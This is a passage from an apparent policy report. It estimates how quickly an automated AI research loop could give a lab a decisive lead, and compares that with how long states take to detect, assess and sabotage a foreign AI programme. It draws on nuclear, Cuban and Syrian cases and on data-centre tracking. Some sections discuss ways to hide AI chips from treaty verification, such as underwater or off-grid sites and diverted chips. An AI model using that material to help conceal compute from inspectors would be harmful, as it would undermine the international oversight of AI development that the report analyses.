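| Immediate speed-up of 2, $r = 0.8$ | 6 weeks | 6.5 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| Chan and colleagues' central case | 4.5 months | 13 months | 16 months | 18 months |

The rows measure slightly different things. Chan and colleagues use training efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden count improvements by their value to research, a measure on which software doubles more often. Three years of overall progress equals 24 of Davidson and Houlden's doublings, compared with ten for a thousandfold gain. With their median inputs and a constant $r$, those 24 doublings would take about six months.

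A lead also depends on the rival's progress, which is assumed here to continue at today's pace. If the leader makes three years of progress in one year, as Davidson and Houlden think more likely than not, its lead grows by two years. In Chan and colleagues' case, the leader makes about 40 months of software progress in the first 17 months, so its lead grows by almost two years. After that, the lead grows by about 11 months every five weeks. A large lead could therefore open within a few months of full automation or take a year and a half, or it might not open at all if a shortage of chips or diminishing returns stopped the loop early.

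The agreement between these projections is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Eth both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and all the projections use the same family of equations and rely on Epoch's data or work by its researchers. An error in the shared method would affect all of them.

In that method, the immediate speed-up matters most for the first thousandfold gain. Raising $r$ from 0.8 to 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's version cuts the time for ten doublings by about a third, whereas moving from the bottom to the top of their range for the speed-up makes progress 16 times as fast throughout. Debate has concentrated on $r$ because it determines whether progress eventually explodes or fizzles. For a state that must act before its rival gains a decisive advantage, the pace in the first weeks may matter more.

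That pace depends largely on how well researchers can substitute for chips. If they substitute as poorly as in the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.5$, 900 times as much research labour could not quite double the research input, and the speed-up would be around the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. If they are good substitutes, it could be near the top. A laboratory could test this before automating by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but note that it would be expensive. They also suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

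## How long states take to detect and assess a foreign programme

Automated research could be very productive in its first weeks, and a foreign government might spend those weeks finding out that it had begun. Intelligence agencies are responsible for detection and assessment, the first two stages of response time. They have monitored secret nuclear programmes for decades, but foreign AI programmes for only a few years.

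### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies usually describe their work as a cycle of five stages. The first is direction, when senior officials decide what they want to know. A state can lose years at this stage without noticing, because recruiting an informant inside a foreign laboratory takes a long time. What an agency can learn this month therefore depends partly on which laboratories its government thought important several years ago.

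In the next stage, agencies collect information through satellites, intercepted messages and informants. A satellite can often photograph a known site within days, but the agency has to know where to point it. During processing, the third stage, technicians decrypt messages, linguists translate them and specialists sort through images. Agencies often collect more than they can process, so an important message may wait in a queue. In the fourth stage, analysts compare the sources, work out what they mean and negotiate with colleagues who read the same evidence differently.

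The last stage is dissemination, the delivery of finished reports to people who can act on them. Secrecy causes delays at this stage and earlier ones, because the expert who would understand a report may not have permission to read it. In 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, recommended giving analysts of Chinese technology in several US agencies access to all the raw intercepts and informants' reports on the subject. It also recommended that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) place staff in a joint organisation.

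The stages form a cycle because one answer usually raises another question, which goes back to the collectors. Suppose each round takes six weeks. In the first round an agency notices a large new building, in the second it learns who owns it, in the third it confirms that the building contains AI chips, and in the fourth it finds out what research the chips are used for. The four rounds take about six months, and the agency spends most of that time waiting for new information, so writing the final report faster would save little.

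### National Intelligence Estimates

The best-documented step is the drafting of a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal judgement that the US intelligence agencies make together. According to a July 2004 Senate report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a fast-track estimate took two or three weeks, a normal-track one four to eight weeks, and a long-track one at least two months. Estimates have taken significantly longer since then. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* puts the usual time at several months to more than a year, because the agencies must agree on a text and their directors must approve it. If a rival's software doubled in efficiency every month, it would become two to four times as efficient during a normal-track estimate, and about 4,000 times as efficient during one that took a year.

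The agencies can work faster under pressure, but the quality of a quick estimate depends largely on what they have already collected. When Congress asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in the autumn of 2002, they finished it in less than three weeks. Parts of it were significantly inaccurate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes, but haste was only one of the causes. A later review published by the CIA found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions. Another two months of drafting might have exposed those assumptions, but it would not have produced many new informants in Baghdad.

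Leaders can also act without a formal estimate. On 15 October 1962, American analysts identified Soviet missiles in photographs of Cuba taken the day before, and President Kennedy was told the next morning. By 19 October the intelligence agencies had issued a special estimate of how Moscow might react to various American moves. But the analysts already knew what Soviet missile sites looked like, and nobody has a comparable reference for recognising an AI laboratory that no longer needs its human researchers.

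### Secret nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. A panel of scientists agreed on 19 September that it came from a bomb, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The United States could identify the test this quickly because it had decided two years earlier to build a system for detecting nuclear explosions anywhere in the world.

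The forecasts were much worse. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA analysts had apparently not heard about the debris. American intelligence could detect a nuclear test within a week, but it had misjudged the programme's progress by almost four years. A state trying to stop an AI project needs to know how far the project has progressed, and the start of automated research will not produce a signal like that of a nuclear test.

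Iraq hid its work for longer. From about 1982 it developed electromagnetic isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. It did some of this research at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they checked only the material and equipment that Iraq had declared. The main production plant, at Tarmiya, got its electricity through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the campaign, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the air war began in January 1991. UN inspectors later found more than 20. The enrichment work came to light in mid-1991, after a defector described it and inspectors photographed the equipment on lorries.

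Two Iranian cases fall between these extremes. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. Iran later told the IAEA that its research on centrifuges, the machines the plant was to use, went back to 1985. Iran disclosed a smaller plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, in September 2009, days before the American, French and British leaders revealed it publicly. Iran said it had started work there in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of building work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

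| Activity | Began | Became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb test | 29 August 1949 | 23 September 1949 | 25 days |
| Natanz plant | About 2000 | August 2002 | About two years |
| Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Two to three years |
| Iraqi electromagnetic enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | About nine years |
| Iranian centrifuge research | 1985 | 2002–2003 | About 17 years |

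Research stayed hidden for much longer than construction. The two plants were large and needed earthworks, power and many workers, while the early research needed only a few buildings and people who kept quiet. This suggests that a change in how a laboratory does its research would also be hard to detect.

The dates also don't separate the time it took to notice a site from the time it took to understand it. American officials said in 2009 that they had known about Fordow for several years. At first the tunnels could have had several uses, so the officials waited until the construction pointed clearly to an enrichment plant. American analysts had similar trouble with a Syrian building that turned out to be a nuclear reactor. The wait at Fordow did little harm, because Iran did not start enriching uranium there until the end of 2011. A state that took as long to assess an automated laboratory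 might have no time left to act.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that inspections designed for declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s, but that the countries involved were all caught or gave up before they had a weapon. However, nuclear programmes allow many years for this to happen. Iraq's enrichment project ran for nine years and ended only when Iraq lost a war.

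Historians can study only the programmes that somebody eventually found or confessed to, which probably makes detection look faster than it is. If outsiders found five of ten secret programmes after four years each, and the other five ran for 20 years and closed unnoticed, the historical record would show an average of four years to discovery, although the average programme stayed hidden for at least 12. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an agency that finds a programme in its first month and quietly has it stopped may keep the affair secret. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so the cases above show what can happen but are a poor basis for calculating odds.

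### How soon outsiders would find a secret data centre

Most of the evidence about data centres concerns how small a site could be and still attract attention. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about ten megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how the cooling equipment changes as sites get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What a satellite image reveals |
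|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very unusual equipment for a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units | Little, since hospitals and hotels have the same units |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive, and the site fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every site above ten megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may have better, secret methods. *How to Catch a GPU* also assumes here that nobody is trying to hide the building. It concludes that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if somebody is.

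Electricity records can help, but only if the state that holds them hands them over, and a steady load of ten megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre already runs on buried transmission lines, because satellites would have seen the digging. Tarmiya is a reason not to rely too much on this, although satellites pass over far more often today than they did in the 1980s. An operator could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

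A state might hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites would probably not detect the heat unless the water was very shallow or calm. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. An underwater site would also cost so much more and take so much longer to build that only a government determined to hide its chips would choose one.

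States can also trace chip purchases. *How to Catch a GPU* uses data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper estimates that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which sets a loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. The data centres Epoch had identified held only 15% of the total, though it was looking for large sites and used only public sources.

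Smuggling makes China's AI chips hard to count. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The lower figure is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which suggests about 1.2 million from those sources. Its total could therefore be from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, and an American analyst could misjudge the computing power available to Chinese laboratories by a factor of nearly two.

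Construction times are the best evidence of how many months detection would take. Epoch AI has tracked large American projects through satellite images and permits, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that they take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Outsiders might discover such a site in its first month, and an agency that spotted the first earthworks would have at least a year before the site reached full power. But these are gigawatt projects that nobody is trying to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about a hundredth of the power, and its owner could build it faster or install the chips in an existing warehouse, which outsiders might never discover.

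*Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers how much better states could do if they cooperated. In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and track every new chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could then find 98.5% of existing chips. A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. At today's total of about 20 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

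The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so inspectors would have plenty of time to look for it. That estimate depends on a treaty that holds back AI research everywhere else and stops new chips from reaching the hidden site. A state that relies on sabotage has no such treaty, so it must find the chips with its own satellites and spies, and it may have only months to do so.

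### Computing capacity and what it is used for

A laboratory could also automate its research in its existing data centres, whose addresses are often public. To detect the programme, other states would then have to find out what the chips were doing.

Analysts can estimate the computing capacity of a known site from satellite images. They count the cooling units, work out how much heat those units can remove, infer the site's electrical power from the heat, and divide by the power each chip needs. For example, 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, which covers the servers that hold the chips but not the site's cooling and other equipment. The last step is easy to get wrong because chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Analysts who assumed chips two years older than the real ones would underestimate the site's capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

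Even a correct figure does not show what the chips are being used for. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI researchers, and they give off heat in each case. The network traffic that distinguishes a large training run stays inside the site, where outsiders cannot see it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who uses it, or how much. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep the arrangements secret. Since outsiders cannot always tell which company is using an American site, they are very unlikely to be able to tell from photographs whether people or AI systems designed the experiments run there.

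The purpose of Natanz was also hard to establish. Officials were still arguing about it five years after the plant became public, because centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In December 2007 the US agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that this did not cover enrichment that Iran described as civil. The CIA's study *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions* recounts that the footnote was overlooked in the uproar that followed, although the civil programme was what worried the US government.

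Informants and intercepted messages are the most direct way to learn what a laboratory's chips are doing. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood other channels with disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications. An engineer inside the laboratory could explain in one conversation what a year of satellite images would not show, but it is difficult to have such a person in place beforehand.

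Better security at AI laboratories would lengthen the time a rival government needs to find out whether a laboratory has crossed a red line. Laboratories have good reasons to improve their defences against theft, but Barnett and Scher point out that a standoff based on sabotage needs laboratories secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and open enough for rival states to watch their progress and interfere with it.

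### Official assessments of Chinese AI

The US government has published several assessments of Chinese AI, and their dates give some direct evidence of how long such assessments take. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and compares them with American ones. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. One of those models, R1, had alarmed American investors and officials about eight months earlier, in January.

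| DeepSeek model | Released | CAISI's evaluation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Eight months |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Four months |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Six weeks |
| V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | One week |

Much of the delay in assessing R1 came at the direction stage. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI published the results ten weeks later. By the following spring CAISI had its tests ready, and the gap shrank to a week. This is good evidence that preparation can make assessment much faster.

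DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which used some non-public tests, found it closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. An American official who trusted DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated China's progress by about six months, and might have felt much more pressure to act.

But this was close to the easiest assessment a government could face. DeepSeek had announced the model and let anyone download it, so the United States needed no time to detect it and could obtain it without spying. CAISI also only had to measure what a finished model could do, not find out how DeepSeek had made it or whether AI systems had done the research.

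A second case did involve finding out what foreign laboratories were doing. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In late January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The two accusations came about 19 months apart, and the agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024".

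The 19 months run up to the advisory's publication, so they are an upper limit on how long the agencies took to work this out, and the real time may be far shorter. The agencies wrote the advisory to help American companies defend themselves, and they may have known most of its contents long before they decided that publishing was worth the risk of revealing their sources. Some of the contents were also recent, such as Z.AI's copying from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, at most a few months before publication. The same applies to Fordow, which American officials watched for years before they spoke about it, and to CAISI, which could have briefed ministers before it released its results.

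The advisory still contains a mistake. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. This makes little difference to a company deciding whether to block suspicious accounts, but a government using such intelligence to justify sabotage would need the correct order of events to establish when a rival crossed a red line.

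The agencies also had help from the American companies whose models were distilled. Distillation leaves traces in the victims' records, and the companies had strong reason to complain. The agencies could not expect such help with a secret research loop, because a Chinese laboratory that handed its research over to its own AI systems, on its own chips, would leave no records in the United States.

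## How long states take to decide and act, and how the total compares

Detection and assessment end with a report to a leader, who must then choose a response and wait for it to take effect. In the best-documented cases, these last two stages took from about two weeks to several years.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In the fastest case, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade four or five days after learning that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane had photographed them on 14 October 1962. Global Zero's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the decision to 20 October, and Atomic Archive's *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis* to 21 October. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, and it took effect at 10 a.m. on 24 October, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 28 October, two weeks after the U-2 flight, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,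 announced that the missiles would be removed.

The United States could move this quickly partly because it had already begun to prepare. On 4 September Kennedy publicly warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba* records that the navy sent six more fighters to its base at Key West on 19 September. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already preoccupied with Cuba on the afternoon of 15 October, before analysts had identified the missiles.

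The two weeks do not include an earlier delay. From 10 September, Kennedy's secretary of state and national security adviser barred U-2s from flying directly over Cuba because they feared an incident. The White House lifted the ban only after Cuban observers reported missiles and the intelligence agencies pressed for flights. The United States had the aircraft to look for the missiles throughout those weeks, but its leaders were unwilling to send them directly over the island.

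The blockade kept further weapons out of Cuba but could not remove the missiles already there. The Soviets withdrew those because Khrushchev gave way. Dickinson College lists a meeting the day before he did so, between Kennedy's brother and the Soviet ambassador, about a secret deal over American Jupiter missiles. A dispute over Soviet bombers in Cuba continued well into November, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998). A state that only threatens sabotage would also have to wait for its rival to give way, and an automated laboratory could keep working while the rival government decided.

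### The Syrian reactor

American agencies had seen signs of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea since about 2001. In 2005 or 2006 they found a large building near the Euphrates in satellite images, according to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They could not tell what it was for, because Syria had hidden its shape behind false walls and a false roof. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) recounts that in early March 2007 Israeli agents copied about three dozen photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. The photographs showed a reactor of a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years.

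Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, saw the evidence on 8 March and pledged to destroy the reactor as soon as possible. Israeli aircraft bombed it on 6 September, almost six months later. Olmert had spent much of that time hoping the United States would bomb it. Israel told American officials about the reactor in April. Olmert asked President George W. Bush in June to lead the attack, but on 13 July Bush said he preferred an ultimatum to Syria.

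Israel then prepared to attack alone. Its security cabinet held about six meetings over five weeks. The defence minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to wait so that the army could get ready for Syrian retaliation. The cabinet voted for the strike on 5 September, and the aircraft took off that night.

Israel had to strike before the Syrian reactor started running, because bombing it later could contaminate the Euphrates with radiation. The pace of construction therefore determined the date of the strike, as Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018) explains. American officials saw the last necessary outside work finished in early August and thought that Syria could have started the reactor at any time after that, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing first. Israel struck about a month later, when it might already have been too late.

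The United States had the same photographs but decided not to attack. The CIA spent about two months checking that they were genuine, under Bush's instruction that the answer "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". The agency had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies called it a weapons programme.

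The false intelligence about Iraq's weapons made that condition hard to meet. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) describes Bush as constrained by an intelligence community that would not support another major military operation based mainly on its data. Bush's advisers also feared a wider war, and so did CIA analysts, according to Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*. Syria did not retaliate.

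People who followed the decision disagree about how much the intelligence mattered. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, had framed the findings to discourage an attack. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, three officials who took part in the discussions, call Woodward's account misleading in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011). In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis asks why the missing plutonium plant reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where it was. A government watching a foreign AI laboratory could similarly struggle to decide if it were certain that thousands of AI agents were at work there but had only low confidence that the agents no longer needed human researchers.

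### Stuxnet

Covert sabotage took much longer to prepare. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Only an outline of the operation is public, and it comes mostly from officials interviewed anonymously for *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012). Planning began in 2006, and the first attacks damaged centrifuges in 2008. In the summer of 2010, the worm accidentally escaped onto the internet. President Obama decided within days to continue the attacks, and within weeks a new version had disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running.

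The operation therefore took about two years to do any damage, but only weeks to strike again once the attackers knew the plant and had a way in. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the whole campaign set Iran back 18 months to two years. ProPublica also reports that some experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had recovered quickly. Even by the officials' estimate, the attackers gained no more time than they had spent preparing the first attack.

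### What makes a decision fast

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about means, but few disputed that the missiles had to be removed. Israel had settled its goal in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor and declared that it would let no enemy in the region acquire nuclear weapons. Olmert could therefore decide in principle almost at once, and his government spent the following months working out how and when to attack, and with whose help. American officials had no such agreement about Syria, so they had to debate whether the reactor justified an attack at all.

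States also decide faster when a camera can record that a line has been crossed. Photographs could show whether missiles were present, which was Kennedy's line, but not what a reactor was for, which was Bush's. The start of fully automated research is more like the reactor's purpose, because it depends on who or what is running the research. Makovsky quotes the analyst Ariel Levite on American efforts to stop North Korea and Pakistan from getting the bomb: "too early, too early—oops—too late".

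Leaders also need capabilities that are ready to use. Kennedy had a navy, and Olmert had bombers and trained pilots. Neither could have built a new force in the time available. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that American defence planning assumes weapons development can keep pace with science, and that AI will make this assumption false. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The paper also finds that states' red lines on AI are unclear, which suggests that governments have yet to agree on the threat as well.

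A fast decision can still be a bad one. Kennedy's group spent its week choosing between air strikes and a blockade, without knowing that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had ordered an attack on the second day, he might have started the war he was trying to avoid.

### Chip controls and the cloud gap

American chip policy shows how slowly a government can act on AI when there is no crisis. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through cloud services. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* described this gap on 16 May 2023. A rule to close the gap took effect 42 months later.

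| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| May 2023 | CNAS describes the cloud gap |
| October 2023 | The government tightens the chip controls, and an executive order calls for reports on foreign use of American cloud services |
| 2024 | A bill on remote access passes the House of Representatives but dies in the Senate |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips; the 2023 order is repealed under Trump |
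| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | The House passes a new remote-access bill by 369 votes to 22 |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect |

The new rule regulates the chips, not the cloud service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China with more computing than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence.

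The rule may also leave part of the gap open. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that if the United States restricted only foreign data centres, Chinese companies might rent from American ones instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for the rule, describes it as aimed at data centres in third countries (BIS 2026).

But the 42 months are a poor measure of how fast Washington would act in a crisis, because for much of that time it was not clearly trying to close the gap. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* listed waiting to see whether the problem grew as one reasonable option. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against controls on American cloud providers on the grounds that few Chinese customers were involved, and GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* argued for monitoring rather than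 a premature ban. There was also a legal obstacle, since as of January 2026 the bureau did not consider cloud services to be exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The government even made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China in the same month that the House voted for tighter control of remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports. Regulators also have to answer to companies, allies and courts, whereas a president can order covert sabotage without consulting most of them. Once the government had settled on a text, the rule took effect three days after it was filed. The years of argument still matter for deterrence, because a government that had not agreed that automated research was a threat could get stuck in the same disputes during a crisis.

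### Decisions in Beijing

There is very little public evidence of how quickly China's leaders would act against a foreign AI project. Their record elsewhere suggests that they too can act quickly when they have prepared. In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, China began gathering an army near the Korean border. On 3 October it warned that it would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. The Americans started crossing on 7 October, Mao Zedong ordered Chinese forces in the next day, and they entered Korea on 19 October. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earth metals two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs.

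In both cases the provocation was public, so Beijing did not have to find a hidden programme or work out what it was for. These dates therefore cover only the last two stages of a response.

### Response times and loop times

The table combines these cases with the detection and assessment times described earlier. It treats the four stages as if each began only after the previous one had ended.

| Stage | Fast | Middling | Slow |
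|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 weeks | 4 months | 2 years |
| Assess | 2 weeks | 2 months | 1 year |
| Decide | 1 week | 1 month | 6 months |
| Act | 1 week | 2 months | 2 years |
| Total | 6 weeks | 9 months | 5½ years |

The fast state already has an informant in the laboratory and produces a fast-track intelligence estimate. It then decides and acts about as quickly as Kennedy did. The middling state needs three six-week rounds of intelligence collection. It takes as long as Washington did to check and debate the Syrian photographs (17 June to 12 July), then as long as Israel did to prepare a strike. The slow state takes as long to detect the programme as Natanz took to become public, and its estimate takes a year. Its leaders need six months to decide, the time between Olmert's briefing and the cabinet vote, and its sabotage takes as long to prepare as Stuxnet did.

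The detection figures are the least reliable, because no outsider is known to have discovered a fully automated laboratory. The slow total is also somewhat artificial, because it adds up slow stages from different episodes, and few governments would be slow at every stage.

How these totals compare with the loop depends on what counts as a decisive advantage. If it takes a hundredfold gain in software efficiency after full automation, the projections described earlier imply that reaching it would take between 17 days and about 16 months, or 2.3 months with Davidson and Houlden's median inputs. The table gives the latest trigger that would leave each state enough time to decide and act, assuming this hundredfold threshold and a capability test that first reveals the danger after a sixteenfold gain.

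| Time from automation to a hundredfold gain | Fast state (6 weeks) | Middling state (9 months) | Slow state (5½ years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 25 days before automation | About 8½ months before automation | Nearly 5½ years before automation |
| 2.3 months | At automation | Nearly 7 months before automation | More than 5 years before automation |
| 12 months | At the capability test | At automation | 4½ years before automation |
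| 16 months | At the capability test | At automation | More than 4 years before automation |

A trigger at the start of automation gives the middling state enough time only if the loop takes most of a year or longer. The state would have about three months to spare in the 12-month loop and seven in the 16-month one. In the 2.3-month loop it would need an earlier trigger, and even the start of work on a new data centre might be too late. The slow state could rely only on a trigger tied to something that takes years, such as building chip factories.

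The fast state can act in time on a trigger set at automation, even in the 2.3-month loop, but with less than four weeks to spare. If its analysts wanted another six-week round of intelligence to be sure, the state would act too late.

Only the fast state can safely wait for the capability test, and only in the two slower loops. It would have about five months after the test in the 12-month loop and about three in the 16-month loop. The 16-month loop leaves less time because it speeds up as it goes, so most of the 16 months pass before the test can detect anything. The middling state, which needs nine months to respond, could also wait in these two loops if the test detected the danger much earlier, after the first doubling. It would then have ten or eleven months left.

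If diminishing returns stopped the automated research loop before a hundredfold gain, states would have no deadline to act by, and a state that attacked anyway would have taken the risk unnecessarily.

### Overlap, preparation and delay

Adding up the stages overstates the response time, because states can work on several at once. In 2007 American officials drew up options while the CIA checked the photographs, and Israel's air force prepared while the cabinet was still debating. If the middling state prepared its attack while it assessed and decided, and then needed a week to carry it out, its total would fall from nine months to a little over seven. That would give it more time in the slower loops, but in the 2.3-month loop it would still be almost five months late.

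Preparation before the trigger saves more time, but neither preparation nor excellent intelligence would by itself let the middling state respond within the 2.3-month loop. If the state had sabotage ready and its leaders had agreed in advance when to use it, deciding and acting would take two weeks, but detecting and assessing the programme would still take six months, for a total of six and a half months. If it had excellent intelligence but no prepared attack, detection and assessment would take one month and deciding and acting would take three, for a total of four months.

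Preparation can also go out of date. A centrifuge plant keeps much of the same machinery for years, but an AI laboratory often replaces its software and chips, so a way into its systems that worked last year might no longer work when leaders want to use it.

Sabotage could give a state more time to respond, but partial damage would add little time if AI software were improving quickly. Stuxnet's largest known attack disabled about a fifth of Iran's running centrifuges. If an attack destroyed a fifth of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory would need a 25% gain in software efficiency to run as many AI researchers as before. That is about a third of a doubling, which takes roughly two months if efficiency doubles every six months and ten days if it doubles every month. The real delay would be somewhat longer, since fewer chips would also slow the research, but the laboratory would keep everything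 it had already learned.

Even if an attack stopped the research completely, the middling state would need the stoppage to last nearly seven months in the 2.3-month loop. The attack would also have to succeed within the first ten weeks, before that state would normally have detected that the laboratory had automated its research.

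## Whether outsiders could recognise the start of full automation

The fastest state in that comparison notices within two weeks that a rival has automated its research, which is possible only if the change has some outward sign. AI companies moved closer to full automation during 2026 and published several measures of their progress, which give some idea of what an outsider could see.

### How much of the research AI does

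Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements that would let the public see inside AI laboratories. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

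The 26% of work that Claude "led" is work at AL4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses, meaning that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and a person only supervises. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, mostly for July, and grouped them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

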